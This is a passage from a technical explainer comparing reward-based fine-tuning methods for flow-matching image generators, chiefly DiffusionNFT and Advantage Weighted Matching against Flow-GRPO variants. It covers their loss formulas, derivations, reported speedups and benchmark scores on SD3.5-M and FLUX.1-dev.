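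The perturbation strength σ controls exploration. The HPS-v2.1 score was 0.357 at σ = 0.1, 0.375 at 0.3, 0.379 at 0.5 and 0.364 at 1.0, where the starting noises are unrelated. In the earlier example with a coarse and a fine feature, the variance of each feature within a group is σ² times its natural variance, or 9% at σ = 0.3 and 25% at σ = 0.5. With MixGRPO's window at steps 6 to 9, it is 15% for the coarse feature and 33% for the fine one.

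### Weighting the flow-matching loss by reward

DiffusionNFT and Advantage Weighted Matching need only the finished pictures and their rewards. The trainer mixes a generated picture x_0 with new noise x_1 at a random time t, as in pretraining. The reward determines whether training moves the network's prediction towards the direction u = x_1 − x_0 or away from it. Any sampler can generate the pictures, because the loss doesn't use the steps that produced them.

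In Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), which Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, introduced, the loss is

L = E[ A·w(t)·‖v_θ(x_t, t) − u‖² ] + β·E[ w(t)·‖v_θ − v_ref‖² ],

written here for the first update after a rollout. This treats the whole picture as a single action. The exact log-probability of a picture would require the divergence calculation that makes this approach impractical, so AWM replaces it with the flow-matching loss, which with the weight w(t) = (1 − t)/t bounds the log-probability from below, apart from a sign and a constant. In practice Xue, Ge and colleagues found that w = 1 or w = t works better, and they used w = t. The loss is then no longer a bound on the log-probability, and its justification is mostly that it works.

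Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, first convert each raw reward R into a number between 0 and 1,

r = ½ + ½·clip((R − mean)/Z, −1, 1),

where Z is a scale such as the standard deviation of all rewards. The loss then compares two velocities with the target:

A flow-matching model can be trained on rewards without stochastic sampling steps by minimizing

L = E[ r·‖v⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r)·‖v⁻ − u‖² ],
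v⁺ = v_old + β(v_θ − v_old), v⁻ = v_old − β(v_θ − v_old),

where r is the reward scaled to between 0 and 1, u is the target velocity, v_old and v_θ are the velocities predicted by the old model and the model being trained, and β scales the difference between them.

With β = 1, v⁺ is the velocity predicted by the network being trained, and v⁻ is its reflection through the old velocity. Training on a good picture moves v⁺ towards u, while training on a bad picture moves v⁻ towards u and therefore moves the trained network's prediction away from it.

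Expanding the squares shows how close the two methods are. Apart from a constant, DiffusionNFT's loss is

E[ β²·‖v_θ − v_old‖² + 2β·(2r − 1)·(v_θ − v_old)·(v_old − u) ].

The factor 2r − 1 is the clipped advantage. At the first update, DiffusionNFT therefore has the same gradient as AWM with w = 1, apart from scale and clipping. The squared term keeps the network's prediction near the old velocity. AWM needs its KL term for this, because without it the loss on a bad picture would keep falling as the prediction moved further from u.

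Zheng and colleagues found that training collapsed almost immediately without the loss term for bad pictures. If v_old is the mean direction of the old model's pictures, that term only doubles the gradient on average. But it also centres the weights on zero, as subtracting the group mean does in GRPO. If the sampler makes small errors, a loss with only positive weights trains the network on its own flawed output, which probably explains the collapse.

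### A velocity that works at every noise level

In the one-dimensional example from earlier sections, with data from N(0, 1), the velocity shift that raises the average by μ at every noise level is −μ·t/(t² + (1 − t)²). If the reward is the finished value, clipping has no effect, and the network can fit each t separately, reward-weighted flow matching learns exactly this shift. This is because the best change in velocity is proportional to the covariance between the reward and u among the pictures that could have produced x_t, which here equals −t/(t² + (1 − t)²).

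Zheng and colleagues call this property forward consistency and contrast it with policy-gradient methods, including MixGRPO. For real images, the property holds only approximately. The optimum of their loss extrapolates beyond the old velocity, much as guidance does, and the result need not match the marginals of any distribution. The derivation also assumes that v_old matches the images the sampler produced, an assumption that few-step sampling violates.

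### Reported speed and scores

Zheng and colleagues trained SD3.5-M at 512 pixels, with 48 groups of 24 pictures in each iteration, and evaluated it with 40 deterministic steps. They trained without guidance, so the model's GenEval score started at 0.24. When trained on GenEval alone, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO, which used guidance, took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times as fast as Flow-GRPO.

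They also trained one model on five rewards in succession and compared it with Flow-GRPO models that each had a single reward:

| SD3.5-M model | GenEval | OCR accuracy | PickScore | HPS-v2.1 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance, before training | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 0.204 | −0.58 | 2.02 |
| With guidance, before training | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.279 | 0.85 | 3.03 |
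| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 0.274 | 1.06 | 3.18 |
| Flow-GRPO on OCR | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.280 | 0.95 | 3.15 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 0.316 | 1.29 | 3.37 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 0.331 | 1.49 | 3.49 |

DiffusionNFT was not trained on ImageReward or UnifiedReward, so its high scores on them are good evidence that the model did not simply overfit to its training rewards. Flow-GRPO might have done as well if trained on all five rewards, but the comparison does not include such a run. None of these scores measures how varied the images are.

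Xue, Ge and colleagues also trained without guidance, on groups of 24 pictures. They sampled each picture in 14 steps and trained on six noisy versions of it. Their main runs used a stochastic sampler, SA-Solver, although the loss did not use the sampler's noise. In a separate test on text rendering and ImageReward, deterministic and stochastic samplers gave similar results. The table gives the score and GPU hours.

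| Model and reward | Flow-GRPO | AWM | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, OCR accuracy | 0.89 in 415.9 h | 0.92 in 21.8 h | 19.1 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 23.01 in 956.1 h | 23.11 in 27.6 h | 34.7 |
| FLUX.1-dev, OCR accuracy | 0.95 in 343.6 h | 0.95 in 40.3 h | 8.5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | 23.08 in 339.2 h | 23.08 in 49.8 h | 6.8 |

AWM reached 0.95 on GenEval with a reported speedup of 16.5 times, though a figure caption in the same paper gives 8. Its final score was 0.985. On SD3.5-M, AWM reached a PickScore of 24.03 after 992 GPU hours, about 1.0 more than Flow-GRPO with nearly equal compute. The Flow-GRPO baseline may be somewhat weak, since *Flow-GRPO* itself reports 23.31 on PickScore and 0.92 on OCR accuracy with a KL penalty.

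Faster iterations explain only a small part of these speedups. If a trained step takes almost four times as long as a sampling step, as in MixGRPO's timings, AWM's 14 sampling steps and six training passes take about 37 units of time per picture, and Flow-GRPO's ten of each take about 48. On SD3.5-M, guidance would double Flow-GRPO's figure, making it about 2.6 times AWM's. FLUX.1-dev has guidance built in and needs no second pass, which may partly explain its smaller speedups. The rest must come from faster learning per picture or from differences in settings.

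Xue, Ge and colleagues attribute the faster learning to less noisy targets. They prove that maximising the probability of a stochastic step from t to s amounts to score matching with the noisy image x_s as the target instead of the finished picture. Both targets give the right score on average, but the noisy one adds a variance of

κ = (1 − t)²s² / ( t²·(t²(1 − s)² − s²(1 − t)²) )

to each coordinate. For a step from 0.5 to 0.4, κ is 3.2, compared with a variance of 2 for the clean target in the example with data from N(0, 1). For a step from 0.5 to 0.49 it is 48. In pretraining experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-64, noisy targets did slow learning, but those experiments involved no rewards.

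### Credit when no step is random

None of these methods measures what an individual step contributed. In Neighbor GRPO, the perturbed starting noise causes every difference in reward, and the trainer uses the same 12 rewards at whichever steps it selects. Noise from other steps therefore can't obscure the signal. But by t = 0.1, the flow has enlarged the perturbation to 9.0 times its original size in the coarse feature and shrunk it to 0.13 times in the fine one, so even a late update mostly concerns layout. In its late windows, MixGRPO instead keeps the layout fixed and compares details.

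DiffusionNFT and AWM assign credit to noise levels instead of steps. The reward can change the velocity most when t is high, because many different pictures could have produced the same x_t. In the one-dimensional example, the learned shift is nine times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, although the advantage is the same at both times. Training on a picture with four well-placed giraffes and ugly fur still reinforces both the layout and the fur, and only averaging over many pictures separates the two.

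The methods also depend on the choices that replace the step probability. DiffusionNFT collapsed when its loss emphasized low noise levels, and it became unstable when the newest network weights generated the pictures at every iteration. Zheng and colleagues therefore sample from a moving average of the weights. The pictures are used for training as well as scored, so their quality matters more than in GRPO. Deterministic sampling worked better than stochastic sampling for DiffusionNFT, especially on PickScore, which is sensitive to grain. AWM's KL penalty compares the network with a moving average of itself, so it lets the network drift gradually from the pretrained model.

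*MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict the average velocity over an interval, which lets them sample in very few steps.

### The case for stochastic steps

Advocates of stochastic steps can object that the large speedups are relative to the original Flow-GRPO, which trains every step and uses guidance on SD3.5-M. Flow-GRPO's developers now recommend a window, CPS and training without guidance. The main results for DiffusionNFT and AWM also don't include MixGRPO. The proof about noisy targets doesn't cover mixed sampling, because it assumes exact sampling with noise at every step and a = √2. With a window, the steps outside it are deterministic and add no noise to the reward.

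Branching also allows a direct comparison of pictures that come from the same noisy image, which re-noised images cannot provide. TreeGRPO makes this comparison and, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues, trains 2.4 times as fast without loss of quality. Xue, Ge and colleagues report that TempFlow-GRPO trains 2.8 times as fast as Flow-GRPO on GenEval. Lee and colleagues' redesign of TempFlow-GRPO needs an estimated fifth of its training compute, which would make it about 14 times as fast as Flow-GRPO, close to AWM's 16.5. The figure of 14 multiplies two rough estimates from different papers, but if it is about right, much of AWM's lead may come from comparison with an inefficient baseline.

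A fair test would run all the methods in one code base with the same compute. Ping and colleagues partly did this in 2026, when they trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore with Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and AWM in Flow-Factory. The reward rose steadily with all three, but the results are only training curves. They don't rank the methods at equal compute or include MixGRPO. Implementation also has a large effect on speed. In the same paper, computing the prompt encodings once in advance cut the time per training step from 144 to 83 seconds. That speedup of 1.74, with no change to the algorithm, is nearly as large as MixGRPO's 1.9-fold advantage over DanceGRPO in time per iteration.
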